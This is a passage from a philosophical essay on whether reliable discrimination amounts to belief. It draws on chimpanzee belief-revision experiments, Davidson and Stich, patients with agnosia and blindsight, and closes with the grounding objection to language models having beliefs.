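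Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees with a formal model of rational belief revision. To illustrate what such a model predicts, using invented numbers, suppose a chimpanzee starts with even odds between boxes A and B. Traces of food alone would make A three times as likely as B, and a rattle alone would make B nine times as likely as A. If the chimpanzee notices the traces first, it should give A a probability of 75 per cent. When it then hears the rattle, the odds become 9 to 3 in favour of B, or 75 per cent, so it should switch to B. If it hears the rattle first, B starts at 90 per cent and the traces only bring it down to 75 per cent, so it should stay with B. The final probabilities are the same in either order, but the chimpanzee has to change its mind only if it notices the traces first.

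The chimpanzees tended to behave this way. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the research, reports that in both experiments the chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first. If order made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur in either experiment less than once in a thousand times (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, with one degree of freedom).

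Krywko (2025) reports in *The evolution of rationality* that Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, thinks many other animals could do as much. An animal would only need to prefer sight to sound and sound to traces. The third experiment therefore used three boxes. The chimpanzee heard a rattle from one, saw food in another and got no clue about the last. The experimenter then took away the box in which the chimpanzee had seen food. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box that had rattled, so they must have kept the weaker clue in mind after getting a better one.

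The fourth experiment compared repeated evidence with new evidence. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the experimenter sometimes shook the same box again and sometimes dropped a second piece of food into it in front of the chimpanzee. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often after the new information. The model requires this, because a box that rattled once would be expected to rattle again wherever the food was. An animal that simply added up the signals for each box would have counted the second shake as more evidence.

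### When a clue turns out to be misleading

The fifth experiment tested whether 22 chimpanzees would respond to second-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it had rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. In the other version, the chimpanzee had seen what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture (χ² = 16.27), and there was no sign that the effect differed between hearing and sight.

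With the numbers from the earlier example, the chimpanzee gives B a probability of 75 per cent after hearing the rattle and seeing the traces at A. The stone would have made B rattle whether or not B contained food, so the rattle no longer favours B. The only remaining evidence is the traces, which favour A by three to one. The chimpanzee should therefore switch to A, even though it has learned nothing new about A.

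The table shows how some simpler rules compare with weighing evidence.

| Rule | Weak clue, then strong | Strong clue, then weak | Stone comes out of the rattling box | Leaf comes out of the rattling box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the first choice | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Go to the box the experimenter handled last | Switch | Switch | Stay | Stay |
| Prefer sight to sound, and sound to traces | Switch | Stay | Stay | Stay |
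| Leave any box with something inedible in it | No prediction | No prediction | Switch | Switch |
| Weigh the evidence | Switch | Stay | Switch | Stay |

Only the last rule fits the pattern in all four columns. A sceptic who combined the preference for sight over sound with a learned dislike of boxes that contain stones would still not account for the picture of the apple, and would have to add something else to explain why a repeated rattle counts for less than a second piece of food. The chimpanzees didn't follow the pattern perfectly. IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence* reports that they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, or 67 to 75 per cent of the time. Engelmann has put the figure at about 80 per cent.

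Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and evaluate it reflectively, which would be a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. But a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of the box may just replace "food in there" with "stone in there", without considering why it expected food. It would then have changed its mind about the box without thinking about its evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* similarly distinguishes reflecting on evidence from merely responding to it, as an amoeba does when it follows a chemical trail to food. Engelmann thinks it very hard to explain the results without reflection. Christopher Krupenye of Johns Hopkins University, who wasn't involved, agrees, but leaves open what the chimpanzees' reflection consists of and whether they might think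 mainly in pictures.

We don't need to settle this to address the question of belief. Even on the less ambitious explanation, the chimpanzee has a state that several kinds of evidence can produce and that it gives up when the evidence no longer supports it, which is a large part of what belief does. A more serious limitation is that the chimpanzees in all five experiments wanted the same thing, food, and got it in the same way, by choosing a box. We therefore learn a lot from the experiments about what produces the state but hardly anything about how many ways the chimpanzees can use it. The experiments would be stronger evidence of belief if the researchers also varied what the chimpanzees wanted, for example by putting something frightening in a box, so that the same clues ought to make them avoid it.

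In a further experiment, also with 22 chimpanzees, a competitor chose the opposite box from the subject. The subject could see whether the competitor had received evidence, but not always what that evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than the other way round. This result is much weaker than the earlier ones (p = .043), and chimpanzees in the experiment with lenses had ignored a partner who disagreed with them. Engelmann's group is repeating the original experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and young children.

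### Davidson's web of beliefs

None of these conditions requires a public language, though some philosophers think belief requires an inner one, like Fodor's language of thought. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) accepts that requirement and argues that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, since many show signs of logical inference or abstract representation. It also looks for distinctively human ways of forming and changing beliefs, including irrational ones. For example, people and some other animals tend to value something more if they have worked hard for it. Because a species may have some of these features without the others, the boundary between believers and the rest is likely to be fuzzy.

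Davidson made a much stronger demand. Suppose a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up a tree. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is up there. Davidson argued that it believes nothing at all, because to believe something about a cat or a tree one has to know what cats and trees are. We can set out his first argument as follows:

1. What a belief is about depends on its place among the believer's other beliefs.
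2. So nobody can have a belief about a tree without endless other beliefs about trees, most of them true.
3. A dog doesn't have endless beliefs about trees.
4. So a dog has no beliefs about trees, and the same goes for everything else it might seem to have beliefs about.

The second premise is that most of the beliefs must be true because, in Davidson's words, "too much mistake simply blurs the focus". If someone told us that trees are small, furry and afraid of dogs, we would begin to doubt that they were talking about trees. Davidson thought that having too few beliefs also makes it unclear what the beliefs are about.

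Fodor would reject the first premise, as he did when Brandom tied concepts to inference. But one can accept it and still deny that the web of related beliefs must be endless. A dog may expect trees to stay where they are, to be too steep to climb and sometimes to have cats in them. Perhaps this is enough for a rough belief about the tree, though not for the belief a botanist would have. Starzak and Newen point out that even on Davidson's view, there is no obvious number of beliefs that makes a web rich enough. If the web can be more or less rich, the states in it can be more or less belief-like. They also mention a three-year-old who believes that her uncle Bob is coming tomorrow. She couldn't define "uncle", but her belief explains why she is painting a picture for him, whereas last time she made him a special drink.

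### Having the concept of belief

Davidson's second argument is about error. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and am surprised to find it empty, I realise that what I believed was not how things were. Davidson thought that only a creature capable of this could have beliefs in the first place:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must understand that what it believes could be false.
2. To understand this, it must have the concepts of belief and of objective truth.
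3. Only creatures with language have the concept of belief.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

The first premise is the weakest. All beliefs can be false, but it doesn't follow that every believer knows this. A dog that runs to an empty bowl expecting food is wrong, whether or not it can think about being wrong. Its surprise may require only that what it finds doesn't match what it expected. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts something like the third premise but rejects the first. On his view, an animal without language can have beliefs but not beliefs about beliefs.

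Vervets seem to keep track of predators well without keeping track of what other vervets know, since mothers keep giving the alarm to offspring who have plainly seen the predator already. Parellada adds that Davidson's requirements would also count against attributing beliefs to people with severe language impairments, which is hard to accept.

The chimpanzee experiments could also threaten the third premise. If a chimpanzee that finds a stone thinks that the rattle misled it, it has some grasp, without words, of the difference between how things seemed and how they are. On the less ambitious explanation, where it only replaces one belief about the box with another, the experiments don't threaten that premise. Davidson could also deny that either kind of state should be called a belief. For this reason, Parellada thinks that experiments can't strictly refute Davidson, although they can make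 his use of the word less attractive. Few people would want to say that the chimpanzee had no view about where the food was just because it couldn't discuss it.

### Knowing that an animal believes without knowing exactly what

The philosopher Stephen Stich agreed with Davidson that what a belief is about depends on the beliefs around it, but he didn't conclude that animals have none. His conclusion was that we can't say what they believe:

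1. We can state someone's belief in our own words only if we share enough background beliefs with them.
2. We don't share enough background beliefs with a dog.
3. So we can't say what a dog believes.
4. We are justified in attributing beliefs to an animal only if we can say what it believes.
5. So we aren't justified in attributing beliefs to a dog.

Stich thought that a lack of shared beliefs would be enough to cause this problem, even if everything the dog believed were true. So his argument is compatible with a dog having its own small web of beliefs, which we can't translate.

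In reply to the first premise, Starzak and Newen argue that we don't demand exact translation when we attribute beliefs to each other. Suppose a boy, Davy, comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains the tears even if Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. It tells us whom his belief is about, but not how he thinks of her. If we could attribute beliefs only to those whose background beliefs matched ours, we also couldn't use beliefs to explain what people did 2,000 years ago. "The dog thinks the cat is up the tree" can likewise be a good approximate description, as long as we remember that the belief is a dog's.

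The fourth premise is open to doubt, because an animal's behaviour as a whole can show that it has beliefs before we know what they are. A visitor to Helsinki who doesn't speak Finnish can tell that two people are arguing from how they respond to each other, without knowing what the argument is about. Similarly, if an animal uses what it has learned in new ways as its needs change, we have good evidence that it has decoupled states, even if we can't put them into words. The premise can look obvious because we do have to say roughly what a belief is when we use it to explain a particular action. It explains nothing to say only that a dog is barking up a tree because it has a belief.

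Starzak and Newen consider the worry that we can't recognise such a pattern without already deciding what the animal has learned. To say that a rat used the same information twice, we need some idea of what that information was. They treat these early descriptions as a guide to which animals deserve closer study. We can also pick out a state by what caused it. An experimenter can find that whatever the rat picked up from finding ordinary food in the second arm that morning affects where it later looks for chocolate. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the rat thinks of the food as food or the morning as morning.

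## Patients with agnosia who discriminate without recognising

Unlike a rat in a maze, people with agnosia can tell us what they believe, and they have plenty of beliefs about other things. If a patient responds reliably to some feature of an object but sincerely says they can't tell whether the object has it, the patient seems to be sorting objects by that feature without the belief that usually accompanies such sorting.

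Some patients can copy or match objects without knowing what they are. A woman known as D.F. can fit her hand to objects whose shape she can't judge. Some people who no longer recognise faces still react differently to familiar ones. These cases don't count equally against the claim that reliable sorting is belief.

### Copying an object without knowing what it is

According to Oliveira and colleagues, what patients with associative visual agnosia see doesn't activate the knowledge that would identify the object, even when they can copy it. In apperceptive agnosia, perception itself is damaged. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* reports that researchers increasingly recognise that agnosia can arise at many stages of visual processing, so two categories are too few. In *Associative Visual Agnosia*, Charnallet, Carbonnel and colleagues (2008) describe a severe associative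 case that current theories could explain only by assuming damage at two levels, one that stores what objects look like and one that stores visual knowledge about them.

A patient who draws a key accurately has taken in its length, angles and notches, so it would be strange to say they have no beliefs about it. They presumably believe that it is long and thin and has notches at one end, but they don't believe that it is a key.

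Associative agnosia is a weaker counterexample to the constitutive claim than it first seems. The patient's drawings vary reliably with the object, so a key and a fork lead to different drawings. But the patient is responding to outlines, and would also draw two differently shaped keys differently. A defender of the claim can say that the patient sorts by outline and has beliefs about outlines. To refute the claim, we would need a patient who reliably sorted keys of many shapes from everything else but didn't believe they were keys.

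These patients show that someone can keep a concept after losing the ability to sort things by sight. Takaiwa, Yoshimura and colleagues (2003), in *Radical “Visual Capture” Observed in a Patient with Severe Visual Agnosia*, tested a 79-year-old woman after a stroke. She identified 16 of 20 everyday objects by touch but only 6 of 20 by sight, so she still had the concepts of many things she couldn't identify by looking. When she could look and touch at the same time, she identified only 5 of 20. Apparently, what she saw overrode what she felt, even though sight was the damaged sense. While she was looking, she mostly failed to apply the concepts she had to the objects she could feel.

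Hiraoka and colleagues' patient couldn't name line drawings, but she still recognised real objects and photographs, so she too had kept her concepts. Having a concept therefore can't be the same as being able to sort things through one particular sense or from one kind of picture. But both patients could still sort things in some other way, so neither case shows that a concept could survive the loss of every sorting ability.

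Failing to name an object is also different from failing to recognise it. People with optic aphasia have trouble naming what they see, but can often show that they recognise it, for instance by miming its use. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* describes AA, who named 22 of 25 objects by touch but only 12 by sight. Ten of her 13 errors by sight carried over something from an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called a pair of tweezers a pencil sharpener and an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". The token was indeed from the past, so she seems to have known something about it that wouldn't show up in a count of correct names. Before we conclude from a wrong answer that a patient lacks a belief, we have to rule out that she only had trouble finding the word.

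### D.F.'s hand

In 1988, a badly vented water heater filled a shower room with carbon monoxide and nearly killed a 34-year-old woman known as D.F. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she woke from a coma unable to recognise common objects or her friends by sight. She could still see colours and textures fairly well, but not shapes, a condition called visual form agnosia. *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* (1991) reports that she could read many whole words even though she failed simple tests of shape and orientation.

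*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes an early experiment in which D.F. faced an upright disc with a large slot set at random angles. When she tried to describe or otherwise indicate the slot's angle, her answers had little or no relation to it. But when the experimenters asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position. A later version showed that her difficulty wasn't with words. D.F. held a plaque and tried to match the slot's angle without reaching out, but failed. She then posted the same plaque through the slot accurately.

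Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, found something similar when she picked things up. Researchers have since tested this many times with rectangular blocks that have the same surface area, weight, colour and texture but differ in width and length. They measure how far D.F. opens her finger and thumb on the way to the block, before she touches it, and fit a straight line:

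opening = a + b × width of the block.

If b is zero, we can learn nothing about the block from the opening. Whitwell and colleagues compared several such studies. When D.F. reached for the blocks, b was clearly above zero, though somewhat lower than in healthy people. It was practically zero when she used the same finger and thumb only to show how wide a block looked.

She understands width and can show it with her fingers. With her eyes closed, she can show how wide five centimetres is as accurately as anyone else. If she pretends to pick up an orange, she opens her hand wider than for a strawberry. But if experimenters show her a block and take it away, her pretended grasp no longer fits it after two seconds. Healthy people's grasps still fit after 30 seconds.

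The information that guides her hand is limited in other ways too. *The Nature and Limits of Orientation and Pattern Processing Supporting Visuomotor Control* reports that she fitted a T-shaped object into a T-shaped hole on about half the trials. On nearly all the others, she held the object at right angles to the correct position, as if she could align her hand with one line of the T but not distinguish the stem from the top. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* adds that she grasps tools securely but often not by the part that would let her use them. So her grasp seems to rely on a coupled state, which is available for the movement she is making but not for answering questions, remembering the block or deciding what to do with a hammer.

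Patients like D.F. can still form beliefs about objects by looking at them, if they have something other than shape to go on. *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams in a patient* (2025) describes AC, who developed a similar agnosia at 29 after a cardiac arrest. When shown a lemon, he named it and explained that he could tell from its colour and surface. The researchers asked him and 11 healthy men to grasp and name 52 common objects, half of which were painted matt black. AC named most of the coloured objects, though slowly, but did very poorly with the black ones. He thought that a black apple was probably a ball with a stem. AC believes that the yellow thing is a lemon because he has worked it out from clues. D.F. doesn't seem able to use her own hand movements as clues in this way, or she could have used them to judge the blocks.

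### What posting a card measures

D.F. became famous because David Milner and Melvyn Goodale used her case to support the theory that the brain processes visual information along two pathways. On this theory, the ventral stream, which was badly damaged in D.F., lets us see what things are like, and the dorsal stream guides our movements. Critics think her results have simpler explanations.

Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*, suggested that touch was helping D.F. Each time she picks up a block, she feels how wide it is and can use this to correct later attempts. Schenk had her reach for the image of a block in a mirror, with no block behind it to touch, and her grip no longer varied with the width of the block she saw. Whitwell and colleagues replied that reaching for a block that isn't there is only pretending to grasp, which D.F. can't do without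 seeing the shape. They repeated the experiment with a real block behind the mirror that stayed the same width when the image changed. Touching it gave D.F. no information about the block she could see, but her grip fitted the image again. The researchers also let her pick up each block right after she had estimated its width, and her estimates didn't improve. These results are strong evidence against Schenk's explanation.

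Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, make a different objection, which applies to the slot task. A person who just keeps the edges of a card away from the edges of a slot will hold the card at the right angle without registering the angle. Hesse and colleagues tested whether people post cards this way by using the oblique effect, the tendency to judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. If posting depends on seeing the slot's orientation, people should post more accurately through vertical and horizontal slots.

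They ran three experiments, with 74 healthy students in all. The slot was vertical, horizontal or tilted by 22.5 or 45 degrees. The students either posted a card through it or matched its angle with a card held off to one side. In every experiment, the oblique effect appeared in matching but not in posting. Posting errors depended on how far the students had to turn their hands, and changed when the starting position changed. In the third experiment, every slot required the same turn of 22.5 degrees, and there was still no oblique effect in posting.

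Milner and Goodale's theory could explain this, because it implies that the dorsal stream is free of such biases. But it also implies that people rely on the ventral stream when they act from memory. In the third experiment, 18 students therefore saw the slot, had their vision blocked, and posted the card a second later, still unable to see. If the theory were right, the oblique effect should have appeared, but it didn't. The students were most accurate with the vertical slot and were no better with the horizontal slot than with the slanted ones.

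Hesse and colleagues tested no patients, so their evidence about D.F. is indirect. The card also went through the slot when it was up to about 15 degrees off the correct angle, which gave the students little reason to be precise and could have hidden a small bias. Other evidence raises doubts about how neatly D.F. fits the theory. Brain scans have shown damage to her dorsal stream as well, and Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is off to one side. *Still holding after all these years* (2019) reviews this evidence and concludes that the contrast between her perception and her actions is still clear.

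It matters less for the question about belief which of these researchers is right. If Hesse and colleagues are right, D.F.'s hand relies on the distances between edges, and it would be a mistake to say she has unconscious information about the slot's angle. But she still reliably turns the card differently for slots at different angles. The constitutive claim is about responses like these, not about how the brain produces them, so it implies that she believes the slot is tilted when it is, even though she can't say so, match the angle or remember it.

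### Faces that patients respond to but don't recognise

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, although they still know people by their voices or names. In the 1980s researchers found that some of these patients showed covert recognition. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, review the evidence, which came from three kinds of test:

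- Experimenters showed patients a series of faces and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. The measurements depended on whether a face was familiar.
- Patients learned to pair faces with names. They learned the true pairs faster than the false ones.
- Patients sorted printed names, for instance into politicians and pop stars. Seeing a face just before a name, or next to it, affected how quickly they responded, although they didn't recognise the face.

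One explanation is that the brain still recognises the face, but the result never reaches awareness. *Unconscious knowledge* similarly suggests that the skin responses reflect unconscious recognition. If this is right, something in the patient might believe that the face is the prime minister's.

Justine Sergent and Michel Poncet showed a patient known as PV eight faces together, and she could name none of them. They told her that all eight people had the same profession. She then said that they were politicians, named seven, and gave details about the life of the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. She did equally well with eight actors, but recognised no singers or television personalities. When she saw the faces again, one at a time, she recognised none. This is hard to explain if recognition is intact but cut off from awareness, because it isn't clear why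 a hint would reconnect them for politicians and not for singers.

Martha Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera offered a different explanation in 1993. They trained an artificial neural network to associate faces with names and with facts about people, and then damaged the part that dealt with faces. The damaged network often failed to produce the right name, but it still showed signs of covert recognition. What such a network learns is spread over many connections, so after the damage the surviving ones still push it towards the right answer, though too weakly to produce it. The network relearns correct pairs of faces and names faster than incorrect ones because those connections need less correction. A politician's face also slightly activates the units for "politician", which isn't enough to identify the person but speeds up a decision about a politician's printed name. On this view,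 covert recognition comes from what is left of a damaged recognition system, rather than from an intact one cut off from awareness.

Weak signals could also explain PV's sudden success, if they add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising a person takes one unit of activation, and that damage has reduced each photograph's contribution to 0.2. One photograph isn't enough, but six of the same person provide 1.2.

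Pitcher and colleagues tested this idea on Herschel, a 66-year-old man who became prosopagnosic after two strokes. They showed him six photographs each of ten famous and ten unfamiliar people, first one at a time, then with all six of each person together. Five weeks later they repeated this with some of the famous people changed, and finished with another round of single photographs. The table shows his results for the six famous people who appeared in both sessions.

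| Person | First session: single photographs recognised | First session: all together | Second session: single photographs recognised | Second session: all together | Second session: single photographs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Charles | 0 | Recognised | 2 | Recognised | 2 |
| Paul McCartney | 0 (of 5) | Recognised | 0 | Recognised | 1 |
| Priti Patel | 0 | Recognised | 0 | Not recognised | 0 |
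| Margaret Thatcher | 5 | Recognised | 1 | Recognised | 2 |
| Keir Starmer | 2 | Recognised | 5 | Recognised | 2 |
| Liz Truss | 2 | Recognised | 3 | Recognised | 2 |

Four times, Herschel recognised someone from a group of photographs after failing to recognise them from each photograph alone. He probably wasn't guessing, because he never claimed to recognise an unfamiliar person. He also knew who all the famous people were when he read their names. Adding up weak signals from the photographs may not fully explain his success with the groups, because he saw them for longer than the three seconds he had for each single photograph, and the experimenters told him that each group showed one person. But he usually answered within a few seconds.

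### The argument that these patients don't believe

The argument from these cases goes roughly as follows:

1. The patient reliably responds in one way to things of a certain kind and in another way to other things.
2. The patient has the concept of that kind and can express it.
3. When asked about a particular thing, the patient sincerely says that they can't tell whether it is of that kind, or does no better than chance.
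4. The patient doesn't rely on its being of that kind in reasoning or in deciding what to do.
5. Anyone who has the concept, can express it and believes that the thing is of that kind will normally say so when asked, and will rely on it when it matters.
6. So the patient doesn't believe that the thing is of that kind.
7. So responding reliably to a kind of thing isn't enough for believing that something is of that kind.

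D.F. fits the premises best. She knows what it is for a slot to be upright or a block to be wide, but gets it wrong when she has to judge by looking. She does use the information in a sense, but only to guide her hand in a movement she has already decided to make. The first premise is less secure for prosopagnosia, because small average differences in reaction time or skin conductance do not show a dependable response to each familiar face. Associative agnosia is the weakest case, since those patients may be sorting only by outline and may have beliefs about outlines.

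The fifth premise includes the word "normally" to allow for people who forget words, lie or get distracted, and for patients like AA. In other cases, an adult's sincere denial is good evidence of what they believe, because we know from long experience that people can usually say what they believe about what is in front of them. We can't assume that a language model can do the same.

### Unconscious beliefs

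A defender of the constitutive claim could reject the fifth premise and say that D.F. unconsciously believes the slot is tilted. Dretske's account might even support this, if experience gave some state in her brain the function of indicating the tilt.

Unconscious belief is not odd in itself. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that strictly speaking no belief is conscious. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Conscious thoughts and feelings are events that take time, whereas beliefs are lasting states that sometimes manifest in those events. So pointing out that D.F. isn't aware of believing anything is not enough to refute the reply.

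But an unconscious belief can explain several actions and conclusions. A man who unconsciously believes that his brother resents him may avoid the brother, expect insults and read hostility into a birthday card. D.F.'s supposed belief explains only how she turns her hand. The prosopagnosic patient's responses are more varied, since the same face can affect sweating, learning and the sorting of names, but they include little that a person would do because of a belief. A patient who believed that the woman at the door was his sister would greet her by name. A related thought can also come to mind faster without the person taking anything to be true. The word "doctor" can make "nurse" easier to recognise even if nobody believes that a doctor is present.

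Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and large blind areas in their field of vision. If an experimenter presents an X or an O in the blind area, many say they see nothing. When pressed, they often guess correctly which one it was, to their own surprise.

Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter", a patient who has learned to guess without being prompted. The thought that there is an X on the left simply comes to mind, much as the answer to a sum might, though he has no visual experience of an X. If he also acted on such thoughts, by stepping around a chair in his blind area or warning somebody about it, then on most accounts he would believe the chair was there. He and an ordinary blindsight patient might have the same visual information and do equally well when asked to choose between X and O, so a test that measured only reliable discrimination couldn't distinguish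 them. But the super-blindsighter takes the information to be true and uses it, while the ordinary patient only guesses when asked.

This also suggests that the ordinary patient's lack of visual experience doesn't by itself keep them from believing, since the super-blindsighter lacks it too. Schwitzgebel might doubt that the super-blindsighter fully believes, because he counts experience as part of belief. But the super-blindsighter has conscious thoughts about the X and would be surprised to learn that it wasn't there, so he has much more of the pattern than a guesser.

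### Whether patients are right to withhold belief

The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that neither patient ought to believe what the unconscious information indicates, at least without further evidence. In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, he says that patients with blindsight don't form beliefs about the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. He argues that this is perfectly rational, because their problem is with seeing and not with thinking. But withholding belief would be less than fully rational if the unconscious information gave them good reason to believe something, so he concludes that it gives them no such reason.

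He compares this with waking up in hospital after a surgeon has secretly put a device in your brain that detects things behind your head. The doctor holds up some fingers behind you and asks how many there are. You guess correctly, but until you know about the device, you have no reason to think one answer is more likely than another.

Smithies's conclusion concerns what patients are entitled to believe rather than what they do believe. He accepts that the super-blindsighter has beliefs but considers them irrational. His first premise, that ordinary patients discriminate reliably and still withhold belief, matters most for the argument about sorting. Someone could accept this premise and reject everything Smithies says about justification. Eric Thomson does something like this in a comment on the essay. He thinks that a reliable connection with the world can justify a belief even if the believer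 doesn't know about the connection. Smithies answers that patients would then be unreasonable to withhold belief, and that a patient could be justified in thinking, "There is an X there, but I have no justification for believing it." Thomson would put it more modestly, as a belief that the patient can't tell whether they are justified in holding.

Smithies accepts that patients can learn about the blind area indirectly. A patient who knows that their guesses are usually right can infer from an inclination to guess X that there is probably an X. They treat their own inclination much as Brandom's listener treats the parrot, as a signal that happens to correlate with something in the world. The sorting was just as reliable before the patient knew it was, but it leads to a belief only once they know this and draw the conclusion.

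### Partly recognising someone

On Schwitzgebel's superficialism, a patient who has some of a believer's dispositions but lacks others may be in between believing and not believing. This seems to describe some cases of prosopagnosia well. Before the experiment, it would have been misleading to say either that Herschel could recognise King Charles or that he couldn't, because he had some ability to do so, which depended on which photographs he saw and how many.

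But we should distinguish his general ability from what he believed at a given moment. When he looked at a single photograph of McCartney and said that he didn't know the man, he didn't seem to half believe that it was McCartney. When he saw all the photographs together, he did believe it. His ability to recognise people is unstable, but that doesn't make each belief indeterminate. If a weak effect on his skin response or reaction times counts as a small part of believing, he may be slightly closer to believing it than someone who has never seen McCartney, but the reply supports little more than that.

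The reply works even less well for D.F. She has one of the dispositions that go with believing a slot is tilted but lacks nearly all the others, even though she has the concepts and words they require. Even if the reply worked, it wouldn't save the constitutive claim, which is that reliable sorters believe, not that they are somewhere between believing and not believing.

### Weak but conscious vision

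Phillips doubts that blindsight involves unconscious perception at all. He thinks patients may see very faintly and be cautious about calling it seeing. People asked whether they saw something have to decide how strong an impression must be before they say yes. They don't need to decide this when they are forced to choose between two alternatives, because they can pick the one that left the stronger impression.

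Signal detection theory shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a faint light leaves an impression whose strength varies from trial to trial around an average of 1, and that impressions when there is no light vary around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious observer says "I saw it" only when the strength is above 2. This happens on about 16 per cent of the trials with a light, so the observer denies seeing 84 per cent of the lights. Now suppose that the light comes in one of two intervals, and the observer has to say which. If they choose the interval with the stronger impression, the probability of being right is

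P(correct) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The observer is right about three times out of four, although they would usually have denied seeing anything. Part of this success comes from having two intervals to compare. But even with a single interval, an observer who said "yes" to anything above 0.5 would be right 69 per cent of the time. The same conscious impressions can therefore look like blindness in one test and like sight in another.

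Phillips also has evidence from patients. One, GY, has sometimes said that he sees things in his blind area, and he can pick out things in his sighted area that look similar to them. When patients can choose between four levels of clarity instead of just "seen" and "unseen", they report weak experiences of some stimuli that they would otherwise have called "unseen". Smithies's argument is about patients who have no experience of the stimulus at all. If Phillips is right, there may be fewer of these patients than their reports suggest.

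Caution can't explain D.F.'s results as easily, because she did no better than chance at estimating widths, and a cautious person who could see the widths faintly would at least get them roughly right. Phillips instead relies on Schenk's idea about touch and an earlier version of Hesse and colleagues' idea about avoiding edges. The experiment with an unchanging block behind the mirror counts heavily against the first. The second is more plausible, but it explains how D.F. posts the card without knowing its angle, so it doesn't imply that she has a belief about the angle.

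Even where patients do see faintly, it doesn't follow that they believe. A person can have a faint impression of movement in a dark garden without taking anything to be there. But on Phillips's explanation, some patients may have more belief than they admit. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of an X may well say they are only guessing. Researchers could test this by letting patients bet on each answer. If patients bet more on their correct answers before getting any feedback, they have at least some confidence that can guide their choices. If they bet the same amount whether they are right or wrong, even though they want to win, that would support the view that they discriminate without believing.

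## When a language model's answers are consistent enough to be called beliefs

Brandom's parrot responds reliably to red things but can do nothing further with its squawk. A language model that works only with text can draw inferences about red things, but it has only ever responded to the word "red", never to the colour. It can conclude that a scarlet car is red, that a red raspberry is probably ripe, and that a tie which is green all over isn't blue. It can also combine facts that nobody has combined for it. Critics of language models say that such inferences aren't enough for belief if the words have no connection with the things they refer to.

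Some philosophers reply that the links between words can be enough for meaning. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to a clear example of either. Such words get their meaning from their place among other concepts, and a system could learn that from text. The argument is less convincing for "raspberry", because people can point to raspberries. Ned Block, who developed a theory of this kind, thought that a concept's role also had to include links from the senses and to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way.

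### The grounding objection

Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find each word defined by other words, and would never find out which one stands for a horse. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied it to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on land. Then one islander invents a catapult and talks about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus wouldn't know how to reply, because it can't connect the words with anything. If they are right, a text-only model can't believe that a raspberry is red, because none of its states are about raspberries.

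Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model's connection with things need not be direct. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model. Most people's beliefs about Julius Caesar depend on a similar chain. One thing can also represent another without either causing the other. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but low air pressure causes both.

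Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a good enough reader could infer what lies behind a text. Scientists use patterns they can observe to form hypotheses about things too small to see, and a capable octopus might form hypotheses about the islands in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence of language models forming explicit hypotheses like this. They also don't have a firm view about the octopus and the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult if it can predict what the islanders will say, but it may not be able to reason about what the catapult would do in a new situation.

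These replies show that a text-only model could have states about raspberries, but not that it does. The disjunction problem arises again here, because a state that occurs whenever a text is about raspberries might be about the fruit or only about a way of using words, and either would help the model predict the next word. Millière and Buckner report a possible solution from Mollo and Millière, who argue that later training on people's preferences can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. This seems plausible to the extent that people prefer true answers.

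Another reply is that models inherit the meanings of their words from us. Someone who knows almost nothing about a physicist can still refer to her by name, because they got the name from people who got it from others, and so on back to her. Perhaps a model's words refer in the same way. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, this doesn't show whether the model believes anything. Someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French isn't expressing beliefs, even if the sentences are meaningful.

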